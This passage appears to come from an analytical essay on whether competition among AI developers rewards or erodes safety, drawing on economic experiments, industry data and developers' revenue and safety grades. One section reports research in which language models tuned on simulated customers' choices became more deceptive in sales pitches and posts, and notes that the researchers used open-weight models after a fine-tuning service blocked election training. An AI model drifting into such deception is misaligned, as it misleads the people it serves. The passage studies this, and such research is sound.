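Customer demand gives developers little reason to prevent the harm in the last row, even when customers fear it. Suppose a catastrophe would cost each of a million customers $1 million, and a developer could make it 0.1 percentage points less likely. That reduction would be worth $1,000 to each customer and $1 billion in total. But each customer would get the same protection without paying for it, so one who cares only about its own losses has no reason to choose the more careful developer. Better information about safety does not solve this, though it helps buyers avoid the harms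 that fall on them.

Liability also deters a company less once the harm exceeds what the company can pay. A company worth $500 billion that causes $5 trillion of damage can pay for only a tenth of it. If the chance of such an accident is 1 percent, the expected harm is $50 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $5 billion. It would turn down a $10 billion precaution that removed the danger entirely. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds that markets discipline companies least over catastrophic accidents that harm people other than their customers. Trout proposes requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer that they own jointly and that would monitor their precautions. He works for a company that insures AI, though he reports that it did not fund the research.

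Some safety work reduces several kinds of harm at once. Training a model to reliably follow instructions helps the customer and may also make a catastrophe less likely. Customers then pay for some protection against shared harms without intending to. They have much less reason to pay for tests of whether a model could help a stranger build a weapon, or for a delay while the developer investigates a remote danger.

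A market can therefore reward a developer both for protecting its customers from losses and for neglecting the losses of everyone else. A developer could grow because its products are very reliable and also because it rushes its testing for catastrophic risks, and no one could tell from its sales how much each had contributed.

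## Experiments on risk-taking and restraint among competitors

The race models assume that developers either work out their best move or copy whoever earns most, but real people may do neither. Experimenters can test how people behave under similar incentives by setting the payoffs and risks.

### A race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people online and asked each to act as a company in a technological race. The rules simplify Han's theoretical model:

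- In every round, each player makes a safe move, which advances one step, or an unsafe move, which advances one and a half.
- Unsafe moves also pay more immediately. A player earns 2.4 points for an unsafe move against a safe one and 0.6 for the reverse. Each earns 2 if both are unsafe and 1 if both are safe.
- The race lasts at least five rounds. From then on, it has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.
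- The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2. Players who tie share the prize.
- The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability is the unsafe share of the winner's moves multiplied by a maximum, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Players who tie face the same risk, but a player who loses does not.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected safer play with a maximum risk of 90 percent than with 60 percent, but players acted unsafely about 56 percent of the time at both levels. They also expected people's willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, to influence their play, but found no significant link. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people and excludes first moves.

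The researchers added the 10 percent group later, when the first results did not match their model. Its members played unsafe 64 percent of the time. That difference is significant in a simple comparison of averages, but not in the main analysis, which adjusts for players' age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups differed from the start, with South Africans making up 69 percent of the 10 percent group, 23 percent of the 60 percent group and 43 percent of the 90 percent group.

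Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, a player can gain from a little unsafe play. In a nine-round race, two players who are always safe tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, that player wins outright with only a 10 percent risk of a setback, for an expected score of about 99 points. Against a rival who is always safe, the advantage disappears only when a player is unsafe in five or more of the nine rounds.

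After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. Such exploratory analysis is more likely to turn up chance results than a test planned in advance. The clearest pattern was that players tended to make an unsafe move after their rival had made one. In the simplest version of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 70 percent. People who began with an unsafe move were also somewhat more likely to make unsafe moves later.

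The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just made safe moves, each step of a player's lead lowered the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. This result is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and not significant if the analysis ignores how each player began (*p* = 0.11). When a player had just made an unsafe move, the estimated odds of another were slightly higher for leaders. People who like unsafe moves tend to be ahead because of them, which may hide some of the effect of falling behind.

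Fernández Domingos and Han also ran their preregistered statistical model, which accounts for each pair's general tendency to be unsafe. In that model, the effect of a rival's unsafe move on a player who had just been safe is less than half as large as in the comparable main analysis, and is not quite statistically significant. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to be unsafe anyway.

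To interpret the results, they built an evolutionary model in which players copy strategies that earn more. It fitted best when selection was weak, with a strength of 0.01 in the copying formula from Han's earlier model. At that strength, a player compared with someone who has earned 50 more points copies that person's strategy 62 percent of the time, only somewhat more than the 50 percent expected by chance. With strong selection, the model predicts almost no unsafe play when the maximum risk is 90 percent, but people played unsafely much more often than that. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that people adopt whichever strategy earns the most.

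Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. Players were also not harmed by a rival's setback. A player who finished half a step behind had made one fewer unsafe move than the winner but faced no setback, whereas a developer that comes second is still exposed to a catastrophe the winner causes. People might be more careful if a rival's setback would ruin them too, or they might reason that they could not prevent it.

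### Two sellers and four sellers

Economists have studied the effect of adding competitors in a simpler setting, the Cournot experiment. Each participant acts as a firm and decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Together, the firms earn the most if they all limit output, but each can earn more by producing extra while the others hold back.

Joint restraint is harder to sustain with more firms, as an invented example shows. Suppose production costs nothing and the price is 100 minus total output. Two firms maximize their combined profit by producing 25 units each, for a profit of 1,250 each. If one produces more while the other stays at 25, it can raise its profit by at most 12.5 percent. Four firms maximize their combined profit at 12.5 units each, and one that produces more while the others don't can gain up to 56 percent. With five firms, the maximum gain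 is 80 percent.

In experiments, two competing firms often restrict output without any agreement, but larger groups do so less. *Two are few and four are many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) found that markets with two firms had lower average output and were more often cooperative than markets with four. A review of later work in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reports that Roux and Thöni replicated this in 2015. In 2018, Fonseca and colleagues found that firms restricted output more when their number fell from six to four, and again when it fell from four to two.

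More time helps two firms learn to limit production, but apparently not four. In a 1,200-round experiment by Oechssler, Roomets and Roth, pairs of firms slowly learned to do so, as they had in an earlier experiment of the same length, but no group of four did so permanently. On average, groups of four produced even more than in the Nash equilibrium.

Imitation may explain the extra output. All the firms sell at the same price, so if their costs are equal, the one that produces most also earns most. A firm that copies the top earner is therefore copying the firm that limits its output least. Alchian expected firms to copy visible success in this way, but here the copying lowers all their profits.

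There are about as many frontier developers as there were firms in the groups that failed to hold back. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, two developers can pace themselves by watching each other, but these experiments suggest that four or five would find it harder. The comparison is imperfect because the 2018 results come from markets in which firms could not communicate, while AI developers can announce their intentions publicly. Firms that overproduced in the laboratory also risked only a lower price, whereas fear of a catastrophe could give AI developers a further reason for restraint.

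### Trading at a third party's expense

Customers benefit from lower prices when firms in a Cournot market stop restricting output, but AI developers that drop a precaution may harm people outside the transaction. Other experiments have examined whether markets make people more willing to cause such harm.

The best-known of these experiments, *Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013), offered people a choice between money and the life of a mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died, and the experimenters kept those that participants saved. Some participants decided alone whether to take €10 and let a mouse die. Others bargained in pairs over how to divide €20, and the mouse died if they reached a deal. About 46 percent of those deciding alone accepted €10, while about 76 percent accepted that amount or less in a market. When several buyers and sellers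 traded together, the price of a mouse's life also fell sharply.

Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values, but other economists quickly disputed this. In *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, Breyer and Weimann (2014) argued that the results should be read in exactly the opposite way.

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) made the most informative challenge in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, pointing out that people deciding alone had chosen once, while those in the market had traded for ten rounds. In their own experiment, participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves or let the experimenters give 60 francs towards surgery for a leprosy patient in India. Some participants bargained and others decided alone, and in each group some played once and others ten times.

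Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir replicated Falk and Szech's finding that people were more willing to take the money in repeated trading than in a single private decision, but traced the difference to the repetition rather than the market. Falk and Szech's counting method may have contributed to their result, since they used the lowest price each person accepted in any of the ten rounds. Someone with a 5 percent chance of giving in in each round would have a 40 percent chance of doing so at least once in ten.

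AI developers also make similar decisions repeatedly, because they release one model after another. If repetition makes people less scrupulous, even a developer with no rivals could become less careful, and reducing the number of competitors would not prevent that.

Buyers can also reward sellers for avoiding harm. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) set up a laboratory market in which firms could make a product cheaply and harm a third party, or pay more to reduce the harm. In Switzerland, many firms chose the costlier method and many consumers paid extra for the result, a preference that persisted over time. FORRT's entry for the study in an atlas of replications lists one successful replication, from 2019, which also found that buyers and sellers behaved only slightly differently when the harm was spread over many people.

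These results count against the assumption that customers never pay to protect others. But the buyers knew which products caused harm, whereas AI customers usually cannot tell which developer is more careful.

### Language models tuned to win an audience

Customers can also reward a seller for misleading them. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether language models become more deceptive when they learn from an audience's choices. They used small open-weight versions of Qwen and Llama, from Alibaba and Meta, and gave them three tasks: selling products, campaigning for election candidates and writing social media posts about the news. For sales, the training worked as follows:

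1. The model writes competing pitches from the same product description.
2. Twenty simulated customers with different biographies, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, comment on the pitches and choose one.
3. The model trains on the pitch that most of them prefer. In a second version of the method, it also learns to predict their comments.

El and Zou then had the trained model compete against its untrained version, and used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to look for false or harmful content. The table gives the results of the second training method.

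| Task and type of deception | Model | Contests won against untrained version | Deceptive before training | Deceptive after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
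| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, despite instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78. Most of the rates remained low, so a large relative increase can mean a small absolute one. Qwen's rate of disinformation on social media, for example, rose by 189 percent, or about three more posts in every hundred.

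The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3-point gain with Llama raised misrepresentation by only 5.7 percent, which is within the variation between repeated checks. With Qwen, the same method raised misrepresentation by 57 percent and brought almost no extra sales. In the sales task, the models that became more deceptive were not the ones that sold more. Training another model on randomly chosen pitches would help show whether customers' preferences or extra training alone caused the deception.

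El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of biographies. The models again became more persuasive, but the rise in deception was less consistent. On average, misrepresentation in sales increased by 18 percent and election disinformation did not change. Three of the four trained models produced less disinformation on social media than before.

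The trained Llama model was also more persuasive to people, who preferred its product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent. They judged only which description made them more likely to buy, so the test does not show whether false claims persuaded them.

This form of selection needs only one company. The competing pitches came from the same model, and the audience decided which ones would shape the model's later behaviour. A monopolist could train a model on its customers' choices in the same way. Rivals might add pressure to do so, but having fewer of them would not remove the incentive to please customers.

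A developer can limit what its customers do with its models. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on election material, OpenAI's system rejected the job. They met no similar restriction for sales or social media. They could still train Qwen and Llama for elections, because anyone can modify an open-weight model.

### From participants to companies

Participants in the race could win a few pounds in about 20 minutes. An AI company's leaders decide over months, with far more money at stake. They also answer to directors, investors and staff, who may restrain an impulsive executive or push a cautious one to go faster, so it is hard to say whether companies would be more or less careful than the participants.

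Experience in business may also matter. The review of Cournot experiments describes a study by Waichman and colleagues (2014) in which pairs of firms cooperated more often than groups of three when they could not communicate. Among managers, the difference was not statistically significant. This is a reason not to assume that results from students apply to managers, though it does not prove that managers behave differently.

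Fernández Domingos and Han designed their experiment so that unsafe moves were faster and more profitable in every round, so their results cannot show whether carelessness is profitable in the AI industry. Bartling, Weber and Yao come closer to testing that, because buyers in their market could choose the more responsible seller. But participants in these experiments could not build up a company over several years or drive a rival out of business.

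El and Zou's simulated customers could not use a product and discover that its description was false. Real customers can return a product, leave a bad review or buy from someone else next time. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented claims and so reduce the deception. Such penalties work best against faults that buyers soon notice, such as a watch case made of the wrong material, and would do little about a skipped test for a rare catastrophe.

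## What other industries show about selection and safety

Economists have used government surveys and company accounts to track tens of thousands of firms from year to year and check whether better firms grow at the expense of the rest. Other researchers have compared how carefully or honestly firms behave when they have more or fewer competitors.

### Do better firms gain ground?

Economists often measure how good a firm is by its labour productivity, the value it adds per employee. An industry's average productivity can rise because firms improve or because the more productive ones expand. In *The footprint of evolutionary processes of learning and selection*, a simulation of an industry, Dosi, Pereira and Virgillito (2015) call the first process learning and the second selection. Economists who study real firms usually call them the within and between effects. These roughly match the two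 terms of the Price equation.

If *s* is a firm's share of the industry and *y* its productivity at the start of the year, the industry's average productivity changes over the year by

Σ(*s* × Δ*y*) + Σ(Δ*s* × *y*) + Σ(Δ*s* × Δ*y*)

The first sum, the within effect, is the change that would have occurred if every firm had kept its share. The second, the between effect, is the change that would have occurred if every firm had kept its productivity. The third is an interaction, which is positive if the firms that improve also expand.

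Suppose two firms each employ half of an industry's workers. One adds $100,000 of value per worker and the other $60,000. The less productive firm then improves to $70,000, while the other's share of workers grows from 50 to 55 percent. The industry's average value added per worker rises by $6,500. The within effect contributes $5,000 and the between effect $2,000, while the interaction subtracts $500 because the firm that improved also lost share.

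In *Corporate performances and market selection*, Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues (2010) applied this formula to manufacturing firms with at least 20 employees in Italy (1991–2004) and France (1989–2004). The table shows each effect's average contribution to productivity growth across about 40 Italian and 30 French industries.

| Measure of a firm's share | Country | Within | Between | Interaction |
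|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Italy | 104% | 41% | −45% |
| Employees | France | 121% | 63% | −85% |
| Sales | Italy | 153% | −30% | −23% |
| Sales | France | 89% | 12% | −1% |

Firms' own improvement made the largest contribution in every row. The negative between effect for Italian sales means that less productive firms gained market share. The interaction is negative throughout, perhaps because some firms raised their productivity by shrinking. These averages are rough, since a percentage becomes very large when an industry's productivity has hardly changed. For instance, the between effect measured by sales is −992 percent in the Italian industry that makes bread, sugar and similar foods.

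Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, reduced this problem by adding up several years before calculating the percentages. They studied 36,144 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, mostly from 2000 to 2007, and split the interaction equally between the other two effects. In the median industry, the between effect contributed 10 percent of productivity growth in France, 9 percent in the United States, 6 percent in the United Kingdom and −1 percent in Germany. Selection was therefore no stronger in the two countries with more lightly regulated markets.

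Computers and electronics, probably the closest of these industries to AI, had a larger between effect in three of the four countries. It was 51 percent in the United Kingdom and about 30 percent in France and the United States, but −3 percent in Germany.

### From productivity to profit to growth

Friedman expected a firm that makes good decisions to prosper and then expand. Winter pointed out that prosperous firms do not automatically expand. Bottazzi and colleagues tested both steps by calculating how much of the variation in firms' profit margins and sales growth is associated with differences in productivity.

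More productive firms earned higher margins. Productivity accounted for an average of 35 percent of the variation in margins in Italy and 42 percent in France. But it accounted for only 12 or 13 percent of the variation in growth, and margins accounted for 10 percent of the variation in growth in Italy and 7 percent in France. When the data were averaged over four or five years, productivity accounted for only 3 to 4 percent of the variation in growth.

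The study's text describes the yearly link between productivity and growth as even weaker, typically below 5 percent. That figure assumes the index is a share of only the variation that the statistical model explains, but the index's formula makes it a share of all the variation.

These calculations compare each firm with itself in other years, so they leave out lasting differences between firms, such as when one firm is always more productive than its rivals and always grows faster. When Dosi and colleagues included these differences in their four-country study, productivity still accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in growth, ranging from 14 percent in the United Kingdom to 19 percent in France.

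Nearly all of that explanatory power came from recent changes in firms' productivity, and a lasting productivity lead made almost no difference. In the replicator equation, by contrast, a firm with a constant advantage gains share every year. Even the effect of recent changes may be partly arithmetic, because a firm that sells more with the same staff automatically records more value added per employee.

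Inefficient firms also survived. In 1991, Italian firms at the 95th percentile of productivity in their industry were between 2.8 and 6 times as productive as those at the 5th, depending on the industry. By 2004, they were between 3.3 and 8.6 times as productive. Strong selection should have narrowed these gaps by shrinking or closing the weakest firms.

Bottazzi and colleagues suggest that managers have considerable freedom over whether to invest, export or enter new markets, and that many firms in the same industry do not really compete. Ferrari and Fiat both make cars, but few buyers choose between them. Fiat grew by acquiring Ferrari, which had little to do with which of them was more productive.

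Success probably leads to growth more reliably among AI developers than among these manufacturers, since few developers would choose to stay small. But the evidence from manufacturing gives little support to the claim that a market quickly removes any firm with a costly practice. Many manufacturers survived for years with much higher costs than their rivals, and spending on safety may put a developer at less of a disadvantage than that.

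### Efficiency and demand

Value added per employee depends on both a firm's prices and how much it produces. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, separated the two by studying industries where they could observe each producer's quantities and prices. Prices tended to be lower at technically efficient producers and higher at those with high revenue for their inputs.

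Suppose one factory makes 120 units per worker and sells them at $9, while another makes 100 and sells them at $12. The second earns more revenue per worker, $1,200 against $1,080, although the first is more efficient. The second may survive because customers want its product, and the first because its costs are low. According to Foster and colleagues, earlier studies combined these two advantages and so underestimated how much each helps a producer survive.

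On this account, markets select firms for profitability, and technical efficiency is only one source of it. The weak links in the Italian and French data may therefore be partly due to measurement problems, as Bottazzi and colleagues acknowledge. The distinction also affects how to interpret an AI developer's revenue. A safety routine might slow growth by raising costs or delaying a release, but it might also speed growth by increasing customers' trust in the product. If the two effects are about equal, the routine will seem not to affect growth even though customers respond to it.

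### The missing firms and industries

Both decompositions cover only firms that stay in business from one year to the next, so they miss selection through closure. *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?* (Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri, 2017) followed new American firms. More productive firms were more likely to survive, but relative profitability had no significant effect, and differences in productivity and profitability explained only a modest part of the variation in closures.

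Industries with very few firms are mostly missing too. Bottazzi and colleagues included only industries with at least 100 firms in every year, which excluded most makers of transport equipment. When they added motor vehicles as a single broad category, productivity accounted for 7 percent of the variation in growth in Italy and 11 percent in France, about as little as in other industries.

Among the new American firms, selection was stronger in services, in low-technology industries and in less concentrated industries. Frontier AI is largely a service, but it is also high-technology and highly concentrated, so two of the three patterns suggest that selection among AI developers is weak. The concentration result is consistent with drift mattering more when there are few firms, but concentrated industries differ from others in many ways that could also explain it.

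### Competition among vehicle inspectors

Competition can change how firms behave even if it barely changes which firms grow, because managers may fear losing customers. New York State, for example, requires cars to pass an emissions test and licenses private garages to do the testing. If the state fixes the price of the test, a garage cannot attract customers by charging less, but it can pass a car that should fail. The owner may then return for service and repairs worth thousands of dollars a year, while the car's excess pollution harms other people.

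Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed about 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a higher share of cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Bennett and colleagues conclude that differences between vehicles, such as cleaner cars in areas with many garages, are very unlikely to explain the result.

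Garages test cars built before 1996 by measuring the exhaust directly. A mechanic can get a dirty car through by making temporary adjustments or by quietly testing a cleaner car in its place. From 2004, New York tested newer cars by reading their onboard computers, which are harder to manipulate. Competition increased leniency significantly more for the older cars, as one would expect if garages were cheating to please customers.

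Each additional competitor had a smaller effect than the one before, but leniency kept rising up to the sixth. Garages compete locally, so a garage can have as few competitors as a frontier AI company does, even though the state has thousands of garages. Competition also reduced the number of garages that tested strictly.

New garages, which had few customers and poor odds of survival, were more likely than established garages to respond to competition with leniency. Garages whose customers were less likely to leave responded with less leniency. Similarly, firms in Nelson and Winter's model change their routines only when their results disappoint them. If AI developers behave in the same way, the pressure to relax safeguards will be greatest on newcomers and on developers whose customers can easily switch.

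Markets with fewer sellers show similar behaviour. Bennett and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Becker and Milbourn of the agencies that rate the safety of corporate bonds. The companies that issue the bonds pay for the ratings and want good ones. The entry of a third agency into this very small oligopoly was enough to lower standards. Ratings rose, which made them less accurate for investors.

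Bennett and colleagues also describe a 2010 study by Snyder of liver-transplant centres. Centres facing competition admitted patients to intensive care unnecessarily, which made the patients look sicker and moved them up the waiting list. Competing centres exaggerated too, so patients ended up in much the same order as if every centre had been honest. Competition changed how the centres behaved without giving any of them a lasting advantage, so its effect would have been hard to see in their growth figures.

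Carmakers may have cheated for similar reasons. Volkswagen fitted its cars with devices that detected when a car was being tested and changed how it ran. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that compared cars' emissions on the road with the legal standards and found more cheating where competition was fiercer. The researchers measured competition by a carmaker's market share and by the number of similar models a buyer could choose.

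### Airlines under financial pressure

Boudry and Friederich use airlines as an example of competition that rewards safety. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose studied 35 large American carriers between 1957 and 1986 and found that lower profits went with higher rates of accidents and other safety incidents, especially among smaller carriers.

Rose's study concerns profits, not the number of competitors, so it is evidence against competition only where competition lowers profits. Bad management could also cause both low profits and accidents, without either leading to the other. Even so, the result weakens the argument that concern for their reputations will keep airlines safe. A crash kills an airline's own customers, makes headlines and is usually traceable to one company, yet less profitable airlines had worse safety records.

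American airlines also had to meet federal standards for maintenance, aircraft and crew throughout the period. The improvement in air safety therefore cannot show how careful they would have been if their reputation with customers had been the only check on them.

### The dispute about banks

Economists have argued for decades about whether competition makes banks take more risks. Michael Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that it does. A bank with few competitors can expect high profits for years and loses them if it fails, so it has a strong reason to be careful. More competition reduces those future profits, which gives the bank less reason to be careful. Deposit insurance makes this worse, because depositors who know the government will repay them don't need to avoid a reckless bank. Keeley found that American banks with more market power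 held more capital against losses and paid investors a smaller premium for risk.

*The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló, 2005) reached the opposite conclusion by considering the borrowers. A bank with little competition can charge high interest. Borrowers who owe more interest need bigger returns to make a profit, so they choose riskier projects, and more of them default. In this model, competition makes the bank's loans safer by lowering interest rates.

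In *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (2010), David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo combined the two mechanisms. Boyd and De Nicoló had assumed that all of a bank's loans succeed or fail together. Martinez-Miera and Repullo allowed some borrowers to default while others repay, so that interest from the good loans helps cover losses on the bad ones. In their model, competition reduces defaults by lowering interest rates, but it also reduces the income that protects the bank.

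An example with invented numbers shows how these effects can produce a U-shape. Suppose a bank lends $100, pays its depositors nothing, and loses half of any loan that defaults. Suppose also that in a bad year twice as many borrowers default as usual.

| Competition | Interest rate | Usual defaults | Interest received in a bad year | Losses in a bad year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 12% | 10% | $9.60 | $10.00 | −$0.40 |
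| Moderate | 8% | 5% | $7.20 | $5.00 | +$2.20 |
| Fierce | 4% | 4% | $3.68 | $4.00 | −$0.32 |

A bank without other reserves fails when competition is very weak or very strong, and survives in between. As competition first increases, it removes many risky loans and reduces the bank's income only modestly. As it increases further, there are few risky loans left to remove, and the loss of income matters more.

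Keeley's mechanism applies readily to AI. It resembles the effect in Polborn's model, where an extra rival gives each developer less to lose in a catastrophe. Boyd and De Nicoló's mechanism is harder to transfer, because it requires customers to take bigger risks when the price rises. A company that pays more for an AI model has no obvious reason to use it more dangerously. Without that mechanism, the part of the U where extra competitors reduce risk disappears, so the banking result is not a good reason to expect a few more AI developers to make AI safer.

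Keeley's mechanism may also be weaker in AI than in banking. A protected bank already earns the profits it would lose by failing, whereas much of an AI developer's value comes from profits that investors hope it will earn if it stays ahead. The prospect of those profits can give the developer a reason to hurry as well as to be careful.

### Which case does frontier AI resemble?

The number of competitors alone does not explain why these industries turned out differently. The table sorts the main cases by what customers could see, who suffered and what the law required.

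| Case | Could customers see the carelessness? | Who bore the harm? | Did the law set a minimum? | What happened under pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle inspection | Often, and many wanted it | The public | Yes, but garages could evade it | More competitors, more leniency |
| Bond ratings | Issuers could see that a rating was generous | Investors | Inflated ratings were not explicitly illegal | Higher ratings after a third agency entered |
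| Airlines | Rarely before an accident | Mainly passengers, crew and the airline | Yes, with inspections | Lower profits, more accidents |
| Banks | Insured depositors had little reason to look | Owners, the deposit insurer and sometimes other banks | Yes, including capital requirements | Disputed |

Of these industries, airlines are the closest to AI in how visible safety is. But passengers learn about an airline's safety from crashes, while skipping a test for a catastrophic AI risk may cause no visible harm for years, or ever.

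The comparison with vehicle inspection is better for AI safeguards that customers can see. Users notice when a model refuses a request, and companies notice when they have to approve each step an AI agent takes. These customers can look for a more permissive developer, as car owners look for a lenient garage. Hidden tests do not annoy customers, who benefit only through an earlier release or a lower price if the developer skips them. Competition might therefore weaken refusals and approval steps because customers complain, and hidden tests because developers want to save time.

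An AI catastrophe would harm everyone, as vehicle pollution does. A garage owner who passes cars that should fail an emissions test barely suffers from the extra smoke, but an AI developer could be destroyed by a catastrophe it caused. The developer therefore has a strong reason of its own to avoid disaster, as an airline or a bank does. However, as with an insured bank, the damage could far exceed what its owners can lose.

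Frontier AI has had weaker minimum legal standards than any of the three heavily regulated industries, and many of its safety measures are voluntary. The New York garages show the risk of relying on written rules alone. State law required strict procedures, but Bennett and colleagues cite studies in California, Mexico and New York estimating that 20 to 50 percent of the cars that should have failed passed fraudulently. In Salt Lake City, a covert audit in 2001 caught nearly 10 percent of garages testing one car in place of another.

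Garages had a harder time cheating on the computerised test, even with just as many competitors. A regulator may therefore be able to protect safety without reducing the number of firms, if it can find a test that is hard to manipulate. Such a test will be harder to find for AI than for cars, because an emissions test measures a known pollutant against a fixed limit, while researchers do not yet agree on how to measure many of the most serious risks from AI.

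Who chooses the tester also matters. If AI developers select and pay the companies that evaluate their models, the developers are like the car owners and the evaluators are like the garages. An evaluator that delays a release could lose the developer's business to a more lenient competitor. Competition among evaluators could then lower safety standards even if there were only one or two developers. A regulator could remove the incentive to be lenient by assigning evaluators to developers and paying the evaluators from a common fund.

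## Which AI developers gained customers, revenue and capital

Anthropic, which presents itself as safety-focused, increased its run rate (current revenue projected over a full year) from about $1 billion in early 2025 to about $81 billion at the end of October 2026. That growth is the hardest case to explain if customers and investors reward developers for cutting back on safety, because the developers with the weakest safety practices should then have grown fastest.

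### Safety grades beside growth

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of AI, publishes the *AI Safety Index*, the best-known rating of developers' safety practices. Outside experts read each company's published material and survey answers, then grade the company in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling very advanced AI. The institute averages the grades into a score between 0 (an F) and 4 (an A). The index covered seven developers in July 2025, eight in December 2025 and nine in the latest edition (2026), which counts evidence up to 3 June.

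The table lists the grades of five American developers with their sales and funding figures. An asterisk marks sales figures that no outside auditor is known to have checked.

| Developer | Sales, or share of business use | Latest large source of capital | July 2025 | Dec. 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Run rate $3bn in May 2025,* $9bn at end of 2025,* $81bn in October 2026* | $81.3bn from its first public share sale, November 2026 | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
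| OpenAI | 50% of business use in 2023,* 25% in 2025;* run rate $50bn to $70bn in autumn 2026* | Seeking at least $30bn at a value of about $1.4tn, September 2026 | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% of business use in 2025* | Alphabet's other businesses | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Earns its money mainly from advertising | Meta's own revenue | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | Fourth of nine, with a passing grade |
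| xAI | Now part of SpaceX | $75bn from SpaceX's first public share sale, June 2026 | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported the latest safety scores. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) gives the shares of business use, which match a survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. Reuters reported OpenAI's plans for new funding.

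The grades are rough. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 in five months and fell to 0.47 seven months later. Its practices may have changed that much, but a change in the experts or the questions could also have moved the score. Only five of the eight companies answered the survey for the December edition, according to Fortune (2025), and a developer that works carefully but publishes little can score badly. eWeek warns that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model behaves. The companies also contest some of the material. Alibaba Cloud and the Chinese developer Z.ai, for instance, deny the American allegations of military ties mentioned in the 2026 edition.

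Sales are even harder to compare. Google and Meta earn most of their money from other businesses, and xAI's results are combined with SpaceX's. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so thousands of companies could use a model without adding to DeepSeek's sales. Only Anthropic and OpenAI depend mainly on selling AI and have roughly comparable figures for several years.

### Anthropic overtakes OpenAI

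Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. It was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Anthropic's run rate is more up to date but less reliable. It was $2 billion at the end of March 2025 and $3 billion two months later, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează*, which cites Reuters. It reached about $9 billion at the end of the year and passed $30 billion by April 2026, according to company figures in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark*. A source told Reuters that it had topped $65 billion by the end of July. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic calculates the $81 billion figure by scaling up 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions to a full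 year. Usage worth $5 billion in 28 days would count as about $65 billion a year, even if customers cut back the next month. Four times the third-quarter revenue is only $68 billion.

Testing for selection requires comparing Anthropic's growth with OpenAI's. OpenAI had almost ten times Anthropic's revenue in 2024 and nearly three times as much in 2025. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* puts OpenAI's run rate near $50 billion in autumn 2026, though Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September that the figure was nearing $70 billion. Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined sales therefore rose from about 9 percent in 2024 to a quarter in 2025, and then to between 54 and 62 percent in autumn 2026.

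Accounting differences explain little of Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue includes the cut that cloud platforms take when they sell Claude, which was about 8 percent of revenue in 2025. Even if OpenAI excludes such fees, Anthropic would still be ahead after subtracting them.

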